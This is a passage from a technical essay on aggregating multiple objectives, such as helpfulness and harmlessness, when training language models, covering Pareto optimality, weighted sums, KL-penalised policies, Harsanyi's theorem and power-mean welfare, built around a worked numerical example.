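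Lu and colleagues give a proof from Kallenberg's result and a second, more direct one. In the direct proof, they show that if a policy isn't optimal for any weights, even negative ones, small changes to its action probabilities can move its value vector in any direction. The straight line between two such value vectors therefore stays inside the attainable set. The changes may have to involve several situations at once. In their two-situation example, no change in a single situation improves both objectives, but a change in both situations does.

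Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, use occupancy measures to extend the result to tasks with a long-run average cost. They show that the corners of the attainable set come from deterministic policies, and that a policy on an edge needs randomness in only one situation. They also prove that the best policy under any strictly increasing welfare function is a mixture of deterministic policies, with no more policies than objectives. With two objectives, as in the running example, two responses are always enough.

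### From convexity to weights

Suppose v is the value vector of a Pareto-optimal policy. The vectors that are better than v on every objective form a convex set, and no policy achieves any of them. When two convex sets don't overlap, a flat boundary can separate them, such as a line for two objectives or a plane for three.

This boundary gives each objective a weight, not all of them zero, such that every improvement on v has a weighted sum at least as high as that of every attainable vector. None of the weights can be negative. If one were, raising that objective far enough would push an improvement's weighted sum below v's, which is impossible because v is attainable. Some improvements are as close to v as we like, so no attainable vector can have a higher weighted sum than v. The policy therefore maximises the weighted sum with these weights.

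The argument allows some weights to be zero. A policy that maximises a sum with a zero weight might be only weakly Pareto optimal, because the sum ignores one of the objectives. Qiu and colleagues show that in tasks with finitely many situations and actions, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a sum whose weights are all positive, because the attainable set has flat sides. Conversely, any policy that maximises a sum with positive weights is Pareto optimal, because the sum rises whenever one objective improves and none gets worse. On a set with a curved edge, such as a quarter of a disc, the end points of the front can require a zero weight.

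This result means that a policy chosen by some other criterion also maximises a weighted sum. It gives no reason to adopt a weighted sum as a welfare criterion, unlike Harsanyi's theorem, which derives one from assumptions about rational preferences. If the other criterion is a smooth, strictly increasing welfare function, the weights are proportional to how fast welfare rises with each objective at the best policy, so a developer usually can't calculate them without already knowing roughly where that policy is.

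### Policies without randomness

Without random policies, the attainable set may consist of separate points, and the argument fails. Qiu and colleagues give an example with one situation and a few actions, where some Pareto-optimal actions don't maximise any weighted sum.

A small change to the running example shows the same thing. If we leave out D and change B's scores from (6, 5) to (6, 3.5), B is still Pareto optimal among the three single responses. But A has a higher weighted sum than B whenever w is above 3/11, and C has a higher one whenever w is below 5/13. Every w falls in at least one of these ranges, so B never has the highest weighted sum. B's minimum score is 3.5, compared with 2 for both A and C, so in this case no weighted sum selects the egalitarian choice.

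A similar problem can arise with random policies if the model can't represent every set of probabilities. A neural network might be able to learn to behave like A or like C, but not like a particular mixture of them. The developer can avoid this by training two models and choosing between them at random for each conversation, but then has to run both.

### Finding the weights

Even when the right weights exist, they can be hard to set precisely. A developer who wants (5.2, 5.2) but sets w to 0.19 gets C, whose lowest score is 2. Setting w to 0.21 gives B, whose lowest score is 5. Of eleven evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1, two select C, two select B, six select A, and 0.2 produces a tie. Equal weights select A, although its lowest score is 2.

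Even when w is exactly 1/5, all mixtures of B and C have the same weighted sum, so maximising it doesn't determine which mixture training produces. Training could end at (5.2, 5.2), at C or anywhere between.

Lu and colleagues attribute the failure of weighted-sum methods to find more than a few Pareto-optimal policies to two causes. Almost every choice of weights leads to a corner of the attainable set, but most of the Pareto front lies between the corners. Many algorithms also favour deterministic policies, which makes the points in between even harder to reach.

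*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) presents an algorithm that finds the whole front, including the points between corners, without searching through weights. The algorithm maximises one weighted sum to find a corner of the front. It then examines the deterministic policies that differ from that corner's policy in a single situation, works out which faces of the front meet at that corner, and moves on to the neighbouring corners. The task must be small enough to check every such policy, so the algorithm isn't practical for a language model, which has a different situation for every possible piece of text.

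Lu and colleagues instead change the reward by adding a bonus for randomness, based on the entropy of the policy's action probabilities. The bonus rounds off the flat parts of the front, so each set of positive weights has exactly one best value vector, and a small change in the weights moves that vector only slightly. They tested the method on four simulated robots, using five random seeds and objectives such as moving forward and saving effort. It had higher average returns than three methods without the bonus, although two of those had to choose from a coarse list of actions. They varied the size of the bonus on only one robot, where too large a bonus lowered final performance.

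### Maximising the minimum with changing weights

There is a systematic way to find the weights for the egalitarian minimum. The lowest of several values is also their smallest possible weighted average, because the smallest average puts all the weight on the lowest value. Maximising the minimum therefore means choosing the policy whose weighted sum is highest when an opponent picks the worst weights for it. In symbols, with v for the value vector and w now standing for the whole list of weights:

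max over v of min(v₁, …, vₙ) = max over v of min over w of (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) = min over w of max over v of (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ)

The last step swaps the order of the two choices, which von Neumann's minimax theorem permits because the attainable set is convex. The developer can then solve an ordinary weighted-sum problem for each set of weights and look for the weights that give the lowest best result. The same method works for generalized Gini welfare, which gives lower values more weight, because it too is the smallest of several weighted sums.

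In the running example, the best weighted sum is 6 − 4w up to w = 1/5, then 5 + w up to w = 3/7, and then 2 + 8w. It is lowest at w = 1/5, where it equals 5.2, and this is also the highest attainable minimum. If the model had to choose a single response, the highest minimum would be 5, from B, so randomising adds 0.2.

The method finds the right weights but doesn't break the tie at those weights. C also maximises the weighted sum at w = 1/5, and its minimum is 2.

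### How a KL penalty breaks ties

The KL penalty that developers usually apply to language models removes the ties. Suppose two different policies tied for the highest weighted sum minus penalty. An equal mixture of their response probabilities would have the average of their weighted sums. But the penalty is strictly convex, so the mixture's penalty would be less than the average of theirs. The mixture would score higher than both, so neither could have been the best.

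For each set of weights there is therefore exactly one best policy. It has the same form as with a single reward, giving a response y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp((w₁r₁(y) + … + wₙrₙ(y)) / β)

where π_ref is the reference model, r₁ to rₙ are the rewards and β is the strength of the penalty. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, combine this formula with the minimax theorem. To maximise the minimum minus the KL penalty, it is enough to find the weights that minimise

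β × log of the sum over y of π_ref(y) × exp((w₁r₁(y) + … + wₙrₙ(y)) / β)

and use the policy that belongs to them. The search involves only one number per objective, and the function is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a poor solution.

Suppose the reference model in the running example gives the four responses equal probability. With β = 0.1, the minimising weight on helpfulness is about 0.228. The policy for that weight gives B about 80% of the time and C about 20%, and both values are about 5.20. With β = 1, the weight is about 0.236 and both values are about 4.92, because the stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

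The weights still have to be set with some precision. With β = 0.1, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.20 to 0.25 increases B's share from about 50% to 92%. A smaller penalty makes this change more abrupt.

Son and colleagues apply the method while a model is writing, without retraining it. Their algorithm samples several continuations and estimates the score each would lead to on every objective. It then calculates the worst-case weights and keeps the continuation with the highest weighted sum. Because it keeps only one continuation, it loses the benefit of mixing. With the four responses as candidates and either of the penalties above, it would always choose B, whose minimum is 5.

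### Combining models trained on single objectives

The formula for the best policy also makes it possible to change the weights without retraining. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, start with one model per objective, each trained with the same reference model and the same β. The model for objective i gives a response y a probability πᵢ(y) proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(rᵢ(y)/β). If the weights add up to 1, raising each probability to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives

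π₁(y)^w₁ × … × πₙ(y)^wₙ

which is proportional to the best policy for the weighted sum. Shi and colleagues call their method multi-objective decoding.

In the running example with β = 1, the helpfulness model gives B a probability of about 2%, and the harmlessness model gives it about 23%. Combining the two models with a weight of 0.3 on helpfulness gives B about 39%, more than any other response. B is not the most likely response under either model, but both give it enough probability for the combination to identify it as a good compromise.

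Without the penalty, the helpfulness model would always give A and the harmlessness model would always give C, so we could not tell from either model that B is better than D. Shi and colleagues prove that without a suitable penalty, no rule for combining such models works in every case. The KL penalty is suitable because it keeps the probability of every response the reference model might give above zero.

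Other methods for weighted sums differ mainly in how many models the developer has to train:

| Method | How it applies the weights | Models to train |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the weighted sum | To the rewards, before training | One for each set of weights |
| Rewarded soups | To the parameters of single-objective models | One for each objective |
| Multi-objective decoding | To the probabilities of single-objective models | One for each objective |
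| Weights in the prompt | As an instruction to the model | One |

Training on the weighted sum is the most direct method, but it takes a lot of compute when users want many different trade-offs. After averaging, rewarded soups runs only one model at a time, while multi-objective decoding runs all of them together. But rewarded soups has weaker theoretical support. Li and colleagues point out that the proof of its optimality assumes each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters, which isn't true in general. Shi and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty, sometimes no average of the parameters gives the best policy.

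Shi and colleagues trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Multi-objective decoding did better than rewarded soups on every pair of objectives, and its overall reward was 12.8% higher with equal weights on all three. It did worse than training on the weighted sum for harmlessness and humour.

The exact formula applies to whole responses, but the method only approximates it by picking the most probable token at each step. This also prevented Shi and colleagues from measuring how far the combined model had moved from the reference model, so part of its higher reward in these comparisons may have come from moving further away.

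### Does linear aggregation rule out the egalitarian choice?

Xiong and Singh (2025) write in *Projection Optimization* that linear aggregation "rules out policies that favor specific objectives such as the worst one". Claims like this are a common argument for non-linear aggregation. Whether this one is true depends on what the developer can adjust and which policies are available.

This is true in practice if the developer fixes the weights in advance. Equal weights select A in the running example, whose minimum is 2. Weights that start out right can also become wrong when the options change. Suppose that C's harmlessness score rises from 6 to 9. At w = 1/5 the best policy is now C alone, at (2, 9), with a minimum of 2. A mixture of A and C could reach about 5.73 on both objectives, but a weighted sum can select it only at w = 7/15. Unlike a fixed weighted sum, a rule that maximises the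 minimum adapts to the new options without new weights.

If policies are deterministic or the model can't represent the necessary mixtures, the claim can also be true, for example when B scores (6, 3.5). It can be true for random policies if the developer applies the criterion to each response and then averages the results. With B at (6, 3.5) and D left out, the policy that always gives B has the highest average minimum, 3.5, but no weights select it.

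The claim is false if policies can be random, the developer can choose the weights freely and the criterion applies to average values. Under these conditions, the policy with the highest minimum across objectives maximises a weighted sum for some weights, and with a KL penalty it is the only policy that does so for those weights. Language models are usually trained in a setting close to this one, except that a network is limited in which policies it can represent. Xiong and Singh themselves reach non-linear goals by solving a series of weighted-sum problems with changing weights. The advantage of non-linear aggregation is that the developer can state the goal directly and let the algorithm find the weights.

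### Tchebycheff scalarization

Tchebycheff scalarization minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best attainable values. It gives the developer more control over which point training reaches on the front. Qiu and colleagues add a tiny constant to the best values, which makes almost no difference to the examples here.

In the running example, the mixture at (5.2, 5.2) falls 4.8 short of the best helpfulness value, 10, and 0.8 short of the best harmlessness value, 6. The first shortfall is six times the second, so weights of 1/7 on helpfulness and 6/7 on harmlessness make the weighted shortfalls equal. Any other policy does worse on at least one objective, so its largest weighted shortfall is higher. The mixture is therefore the only policy that minimises the largest weighted shortfall, even without a KL penalty.

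A small error in the weights also has less effect. If the weight on helpfulness is 0.15 instead of 1/7, the best value vector moves only to about (5.31, 5.17). The weights also have a fairly concrete meaning, because they usually fix the ratio between the shortfalls. A developer can ask for harmlessness to stay six times closer to its best value than helpfulness does, without knowing the slope of the front.

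Tchebycheff scalarization also works for deterministic policies. When B scores (6, 3.5), weights of 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness give B a largest weighted shortfall of 1.6, compared with 2.4 for A and 3.2 for C, so B is the optimum. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, the method can find every Pareto-optimal policy, whether or not policies can be random.

However, with some weights a Pareto-optimal policy can tie with one that is only weakly Pareto optimal, since the rule depends only on the largest shortfall. Qiu and colleagues also analyse a smooth version in which every objective has at least a small effect, which makes it easier to tell these policies apart. Both versions depend on the units of the rewards and require the developer to estimate the best attainable value on each objective.

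The rule is also harder to optimise than a weighted sum. Standard methods for multi-step tasks add up rewards one step at a time, and the largest of several shortfalls can't be split into steps like this. Qiu and colleagues solve this by rewriting the largest shortfall as the highest weighted average of the shortfalls over all choices of weights. Their algorithm repeatedly shifts weight towards the objectives that are furthest behind and improves the policy for the current weights, so each step is again a weighted-sum problem. The algorithm relies on random policies, and they leave open how to optimise the rule efficiently for deterministic policies, the case in which weighted sums can miss part of the front.

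## Does respecting unanimous preference commit a policy to utilitarianism?

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that anyone who handles risk rationally and respects unanimous preferences must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. He presented this as an argument for utilitarianism. If the argument succeeds, a developer who serves several parties has less freedom than the Pareto front suggests. The Nash product, the egalitarian minimum and every other non-linear rule would then be irrational or sometimes violate a unanimous preference.

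### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. For a single prompt, a random policy is a lottery over responses. There are three premises:

1. Each party ranks lotteries by expected utility.
2. Society also ranks lotteries by expected utility. "Society" here means whoever ranks them on the parties' behalf, such as a developer.
3. If every party is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. This condition is known as Pareto indifference.

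John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a ranking of lotteries has an expected-utility form exactly when it orders all lotteries consistently, has no sudden jumps, and satisfies independence. Independence means that someone who prefers lottery p to lottery q also prefers the mixture containing p when each is mixed with any third lottery in the same proportions. Such a ranking determines the utility of every outcome, except for the choice of the scale's zero and unit.

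From these premises it follows that society's utility function is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities plus a constant:

W = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b

Suppose the scores in the running example are the utilities of two parties, so the responses are A (10, 2), B (6, 5), C (2, 6) and D (5, 4.5). Both parties are indifferent between D and a lottery that gives A with probability 3/8 and C with probability 5/8, so Pareto indifference requires the developer to be indifferent too. If the developer gives A and C a utility of 0, D must also have a utility of 0. If the developer gives B a utility of 2, the only weighted sum that fits these numbers is u₁ + 2u₂ − 14. The developer has then given the second party twice the weight of the first, perhaps without thinking about how to weigh them.

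The general proof takes three steps. D'Aspremont and Mongin use much the same reasoning in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*.

1. By Pareto indifference, two lotteries with the same value vector have the same utility for society. Society's utility therefore depends only on the value vector v, and we can write it as F(v).
2. Mixing two lotteries averages their value vectors. Because society ranks by expected utility, mixing also averages society's utilities. So F(tv + (1 − t)v′) = tF(v) + (1 − t)F(v′) for any probability t.
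3. A function with this property has no curvature, so it must be a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) weakens the Pareto condition, so that when everyone prefers x to y, society only has to avoid ranking x significantly below y. If the violations of unanimity are small, the resulting ranking is still close to a weighted sum.

### Positive, unique and equal weights

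Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. A developer could reverse the ranking above by giving A, C and D a utility of 0 and B a utility of −2. This developer is indifferent whenever both parties are, but prefers D to B even though both parties prefer B to D. Strong Pareto rules this out by adding that society must prefer one lottery to another if at least one party does and no party prefers the reverse. The weights can then all be positive.

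The weights are unique if, for each party, there are two lotteries between which only that party has a preference, a condition called Independent Prospects. The example meets this condition. The even mixture of A and C, at (6, 4), differs from B only for the second party, and it differs from the mixture of A and B at (7.33, 4) only for the first. The condition fails if we add a third party whose utility is always u₁ + u₂. The sum u₁ + u₂ + u₃ then equals both 2u₁ + 2u₂ and 3u₁ + 3u₂ − u₃, so we can't tell from the developer's ranking how much the third party counts.

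Having many different parties and few options causes another problem. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that if preferences are diverse enough, every possible expected-utility ranking of the options is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. In the example, adding a third party with a utility of 1 for D and 0 for the other responses is enough. The parties are then no longer all indifferent between D and the lottery over A and C, so the developer can give the four responses any utilities, subject only to the requirement that the weights be positive.

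Doubling the numbers for one party's utility halves that party's weight without changing anyone's preferences. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) therefore argues that the theorem can't establish equal weights unless the size of the utility numbers carries information beyond those preferences.

Amartya Sen raised the related objection that Harsanyi considered one fixed collection of utility functions, so the weights might have been different for another collection. Utilitarianism gives everyone the same weight, whatever they want. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answered this objection by considering rules that accept any collection of utility functions. He added the condition that society's ranking of two lotteries depends only on the parties' utilities for those two. The same weights then apply to every collection. They are equal if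 the rule also satisfies anonymity, meaning that swapping the parties' utility functions does not change society's ranking.

Mongin also identified where the argument relies on comparisons between people. Once society's ranking depends only on the parties' utilities, independence is equivalent to requiring that the ranking stay the same when we multiply all the parties' utilities by the same positive number or add a constant to any party's utilities. The ranking may change if we rescale only one party's utilities. Mongin proved that if separate rescaling made no difference either, one party would be a dictator, meaning that society would share all of that party's strict preferences. A developer with a separately trained reward model for each party therefore has to choose a common unit to give every party some influence.

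### One policy or a whole ranking

Harsanyi's theorem is easy to confuse with the result that, if policies can be random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the objectives. The weights in that result depend on the policy, whereas in Harsanyi's theorem the same weights have to fit every comparison in a ranking of all lotteries.

The economist Takashi Negishi used the single-policy result in 1960 to study markets. A competitive equilibrium is Pareto optimal under standard assumptions, so it maximises a weighted sum of the consumers' utilities. The weights, now called Negishi weights, are higher for consumers who gain less utility from an extra unit of income, usually the rich. Suppose two people share 100 units of income, and each person's utility is the logarithm of their share. If one has 90 and the other has 10, this division maximises the weighted sum with weights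 of 0.9 and 0.1. Such weights can be found for any division of the income, however unequal, so their existence is no reason to approve of the division.

The egalitarian minimum shows the difference between the two results. In the running example, the egalitarian choice maximises a weighted sum only if the first party's weight is 1/5. If C improves to (2, 9), that weight has to be 7/15, so no fixed weights fit both choices.

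The egalitarian rule violates the independence premise. A and C both have a minimum of 2, so the rule is indifferent between them. Under independence, an even mixture of A and C would be exactly as good as C. But the mixture has a minimum of 4, so the egalitarian rule ranks it higher. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that fairness can give society good reasons to prefer such a mixture. Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism is therefore only as strong as the case for imposing independence on society.

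Papers on AI sometimes merge Harsanyi's theorem about social rankings with a separate result about Pareto-optimal policies. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) credits Harsanyi with showing that a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of the parties' utilities if they share the same beliefs. Under that condition the policy does maximise such a sum for some choice of weights, but this follows from the convexity of the attainable set. It doesn't require society to rank lotteries, so it can't show that such a ranking should be utilitarian.

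### Do the utilities measure welfare?

Sen also objected that Harsanyi's theorem yields "only linearity". Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe a person's choices between risky options, and their scale may differ from that of well-being, which is what utilitarians want to add up.

Suppose two people each have a utility equal to the square root of their welfare. Both prefer a guaranteed welfare of 36 to an even chance of 100 or 0, because the guaranteed option has a utility of 6 and the gamble has an expected utility of 5. Giving them welfare levels of (100, 0) rather than (36, 36) produces higher total welfare (100 compared with 72) but a lower sum of utilities (10 compared with 12). Although Harsanyi's rule is linear in utility, here it ranks equal welfare above higher total welfare, a ranking that a classical utilitarian would reject.

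John Weymark, who surveyed the debate in 1991, stressed that even the linearity depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. If a person's expected utility is never negative, we can square it without changing how that person ranks lotteries. Society's utility would then be a sum of square roots of the new numbers. Since both sets of numbers describe the same preferences, Weymark concluded that it doesn't matter ethically whether the formula is linear.

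One reply is to add an axiom that connects attitudes to risk with the size of welfare differences. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, consider this question-begging, because the axiom assumes the connection that Sen doubted. They propose an indirect argument:

1. Start with a classical utilitarian who ranks outcomes without risk by total welfare.
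2. Assume that this person can extend the ranking to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's premises.
3. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking is a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The ranking of riskless outcomes is therefore a sum of welfare levels and also a weighted sum of utilities.
4. If people's welfare levels can vary continuously and independently of each other, both can be true only if each person's utility is a linear function of his or her welfare.
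5. Anyone else who meets Harsanyi's premises must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare levels.

The people with square-root utilities don't fit the second step. Total welfare is the same at (100, 0), (0, 100) and (50, 50). A weighted sum of square roots is the same at the first two only if the weights are equal. With both weights set to 1, the sum is 10 at each of those two and about 14.1 at (50, 50). No weights can reproduce the utilitarian's ranking, so that ranking has no extension that meets Harsanyi's premises.

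A utilitarian who cares about welfare rather than preferences has a reason to reject the second step, although Fleurbaey and Mongin write that they know of no utilitarian theorist who would. Suppose two people both prefer a certain welfare of 36 each to an even chance that both have 100 or both have 0. The gamble has a higher expected total, 100 compared with 72, so someone who maximises expected total welfare would overrule them. The argument therefore works best for utilitarians who, like Harsanyi, defer to people's own attitudes to risk.

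The fourth step can also be a problem for a shared model. People's welfare levels can easily vary independently when each person consumes different goods. But a single policy that gives everyone the same responses is a public good, which everyone receives alike. When all goods are public, Fleurbaey and Mongin's main result requires that no two people have the same preferences. They prove a more general version for less diverse groups, but its weights may be neither unique nor positive.

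Learned rewards widen the gap Sen pointed out. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) takes the average utility of a population as the target for training a language model and cites Harsanyi's theorem as justification. It models each user's choices with Bradley–Terry. Users never choose between lotteries, so their comparisons give no evidence about their attitudes to risk. Average utility may still be a sensible target, but Harsanyi's theorem supports it only if these utilities match the ones people would reveal in choices under risk.

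### Qualities in the place of people

Harsanyi's first premise doesn't directly apply to helpfulness and harmlessness, because these qualities have no preferences over lotteries. A developer can use each quality's average score in place of a person's expected utility. But the developer has to decide whether a guaranteed helpfulness score of 6 is as good as an even chance of 10 or 2, whereas a person's choices under risk would determine this.

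Pareto indifference is harder to defend. Suppose one policy gives a response that scores (10, 10) half the time and one that scores (0, 0) otherwise. Another gives a response that scores (10, 0) half the time and one that scores (0, 10) otherwise. Both policies average (5, 5), so Pareto indifference would require the developer to be indifferent between them. Many developers would prefer the first policy, because a (10, 0) response might contain accurate instructions for making a poison, while a (0, 0) response might just be a pointless insult.

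If the scores were two people's utilities, Pareto indifference would at least have a justification, because neither person would mind which policy the developer chose. That justification doesn't apply when the scores measure qualities. The corresponding condition in decision theory is additive independence, under which only the separate probability distribution of each quality matters. Peter Fishburn showed in the 1960s that an expected-utility maximiser's utility is a sum with one term for each quality if and only if this condition holds. Whether it holds depends on what the decision-maker wants, which rationality alone doesn't determine.

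A developer can therefore satisfy the expected-utility axioms without adding up helpfulness and harmlessness. For example, the developer could multiply the two scores for each response and then average the products. The first policy would then average 50 and the second 0. Skalse and Abate proved a counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning, but it concerns what a single reward can express, so it doesn't make indifference between the two policies any more reasonable.

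If the developer is acting for users, the theorem applies more naturally to the users' utilities for whole responses. The sum is then across users. Each user's utility can combine a response's qualities in any way, including by multiplication, and a helpful answer can be worse for a user because it is harmful.

### When the parties hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities in each lottery. If real parties disagree about those probabilities, respecting unanimous preference can conflict with the theorem's other premises.

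Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each of them gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The robot's camera will show the cake with either a red or a green tint, which makes no difference to the cake itself. Alice thinks that red has a probability of 90%, and Bob thinks that green does. By their own beliefs, they expect these utilities from four possible policies:

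| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always split the cake | 20 | 20 |
| All to Alice if red, all to Bob if green | 27 | 27 |
| Split if red, all to Bob if green | 18 | 29 |
| Always give it all to Alice | 30 | 0 |

The second policy is effectively a bet on the tint, and both parties prefer it to splitting the cake. Suppose that society has its own probability p for red and adds the two utilities with equal weights. The bet is then worth 30p + 30(1 − p) = 30 and splitting is worth 40, so society prefers to split whatever p is, even though both parties prefer the bet. With weights that add up to 1, the bet can beat splitting only if one party's weight is above 2/3. In that case, always giving that party the whole cake is at least as good as the bet.

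This conflict is general. In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser studied rules that merge the parties' probabilities, separately merge their utilities, and then maximise expected utility. They proved that, under mild further conditions, no such rule always respects unanimity unless one party's beliefs always prevail. Mongin reached a similar conclusion in 1995 without assuming that society merges probabilities and utilities separately. If the parties' beliefs and utilities differ enough, a society that maximises expected utility with one set of probabilities can respect unanimity only by copying one party's preferences and ignoring everyone else's.

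### Shifting weight towards better predictions

Critch keeps unanimity and gives up the idea that society has a single set of beliefs. He assumes that the parties agree on a policy before the machine makes any observations, and that the machine can choose at random between policies at the start. He proves that a policy is then Pareto optimal if and only if there are non-negative starting weights w₁ and w₂, adding up to 1, for which it maximises the following after every sequence of observations:

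w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

P₁ is the probability that party 1 gave to those observations in advance, taking the machine's own actions into account. E₁ is the utility that party 1 would now expect from the policy, according to party 1's own beliefs. P₂ and E₂ are the same for party 2. (By "Pareto optimal" Critch means weakly Pareto optimal.)

The proof treats the two parties' outlooks as two possible worlds. A hidden coin toss selects party 1's world with probability w₁ and party 2's world otherwise. In each party's world, events follow that party's beliefs, and outcomes are valued by that party's utility function. A machine that maximises expected utility across both worlds is Pareto optimal. As the machine observes more, it updates its probability for each world by Bayes' rule, and these probabilities serve as the parties' weights.

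With equal starting weights in the cake example, a red tint changes the weights to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for splitting it, so the robot gives it all to her. After a green tint, it gives the whole cake to Bob. This bet is optimal whenever Alice's starting weight is between 2/11 and 9/11.

Milder disagreements can have large effects over time. Suppose that the robot divides a new cake every day, that utilities add up across days, and that the tints are independent. Alice thinks each day's tint has a 60% chance of being red, and Bob thinks the chance is 40%. Each red tint multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 1.5, and each green tint divides it by 1.5. The robot gives Alice the whole cake when the ratio is above 2. If the weights start equal, the robot splits the first cake whatever the tint, but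 Alice gets a whole cake once there have been two more reds than greens. If 60 of the first 100 tints are red, the ratio is about 3,300 to 1, and Bob is unlikely ever to get any cake again.

Desai and colleagues tested this behaviour in FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent walks across ice. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move would fail with probability 0.2. When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. The second party had given those eight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the weight ratio had shifted by a factor of about 6 in favour of the first party.

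On slippery ice, the same policy's first move failed. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell permanently to zero and the agent went to goal 2. Overconfidence is therefore especially damaging under this rule.

They also used 100 simulated runs from each position to estimate the losing party's expected reward as the agent moved. On the ice where moves always succeeded, the second party's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then dropped sharply. A party in this position might want to end the cooperation, so the agreement has to be binding. The experiment illustrates the theorem in a very simple setting and doesn't test whether real parties would accept the result.

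### Spurious unanimity

Alice and Bob agree on the bet only because they disagree about the tint. Mongin called this "spurious unanimity", in which opposed beliefs and opposed interests happen to produce the same preference. No single probability for red could make both prefer the bet to splitting the cake, because Alice would need it to be above 2/3 and Bob below 1/3.

Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed in 2014 that one option should count as better than another only if everyone prefers it and some single belief would justify all their preferences. The bet fails this test, but an agreement to insure someone against a loss can pass it, because both sides may gain even if they agree on the risk.

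Other proposals apply unanimity to fewer comparisons so that society can have beliefs of its own. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes such a result for parties who each consider a set of probability distributions rather than just one. Under a weaker Pareto principle, every distribution that society considers must be a weighted average of the parties' distributions.

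Critch's rule seems most suitable for parties who negotiate as equals and know each other's views. He assumes they have already taken each other's beliefs into account and still disagree. If Bob has private information about the camera, Alice should learn from it before she bets. Critch also notes that the parties may have reasons to misreport their beliefs.

The case is weaker for a public assistant whose users haven't agreed to bet their influence on their predictions. If the same weights applied to every decision, a group that was wrong about economic growth would also lose influence over unrelated decisions. A developer could instead average the users' beliefs and keep their weights fixed. With an average belief of 50% and equal weights, the robot would split the cake, although Alice and Bob would each have expected 7 more from the bet.

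## How do utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian aggregation choose among Pareto-optimal policies?

A developer who accepts all of Harsanyi's premises must rank policies by a weighted sum. A developer who rejects one, such as the requirement that society's ranking satisfy independence, can use other welfare functions. The best known are the Nash product and the egalitarian minimum. Both belong, with the utilitarian sum, to the power means, a family of functions that differ only in how much extra weight they give to low values. This section applies all three to a policy's average values rather than to each response.

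### The power mean

For positive values v₁, …, vₙ, the power mean with exponent p is

M_p(v) = ((v₁^p + … + vₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The power mean of n positive values, ((v₁^p + … + vₙ^p)/n)^(1/p), is the ordinary average when p = 1, so it ranks policies in the same order as the utilitarian sum. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but it has a limit there. When p is close to 0, v^p is about 1 + p ln v, so the average of these terms is about 1 + p times the average logarithm. Raising that to the power 1/p gives, in the limit, the exponential of the average logarithm. This is the geometric mean (v₁ × … × vₙ)^(1/n), which ranks policies in the same order as the Nash product. As p falls towards minus infinity, the term for the lowest value outgrows all the others, and the power mean approaches the minimum.

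For response A in the running example, with values (10, 2), the power mean is 6 at p = 1, 4.47 at p = 0, 3.33 at p = −1 and 2.14 at p = −10. It approaches 2, the smaller value, as p goes to −∞. Lowering p always lowers the power mean unless all the values are equal.

The exponent also determines how much a gain on one objective counts relative to a gain on another. A small gain on an objective with value v raises welfare in proportion to v^(p−1). At A, a small gain in harmlessness counts as much as an equal gain in helpfulness if p = 1, five times as much if p = 0, and 25 times as much if p = −1. Work on resource allocation often calls the family "alpha-fairness", with alpha equal to 1 − p, so *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists Nash welfare under alpha = 1.

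### The best policy at each exponent

The other responses in the example are B (6, 5), C (2, 6) and D (5, 4.5), and the model can mix them. Moving from B towards A gains 4 points of helpfulness for every 3 points of harmlessness lost. This is worthwhile as long as a point of harmlessness is worth less than 4/3 points of helpfulness. Its worth in helpfulness is (v₁/v₂)^(1−p), so the best mixture of A and B has

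v₁/v₂ = (4/3)^(1/(1−p))

For the Nash rule the ratio is 4/3. The policy that achieves it gives A with probability 1/12 and B with probability 11/12, and its value vector is (6.33, 4.75). Between B and C the trade is much steeper, at 4 points of helpfulness for each point of harmlessness, so only very low exponents favour a mixture of those two:

| Exponent p | Best policy |
|---|---|
| 0.82 to 1 | A |
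| −0.58 to 0.82 | A mixture of A and B |
| −6.60 to −0.58 | B |
| Below −6.60 | A mixture of B and C, approaching (5.2, 5.2) |

The three named rules therefore lead to three different policies:

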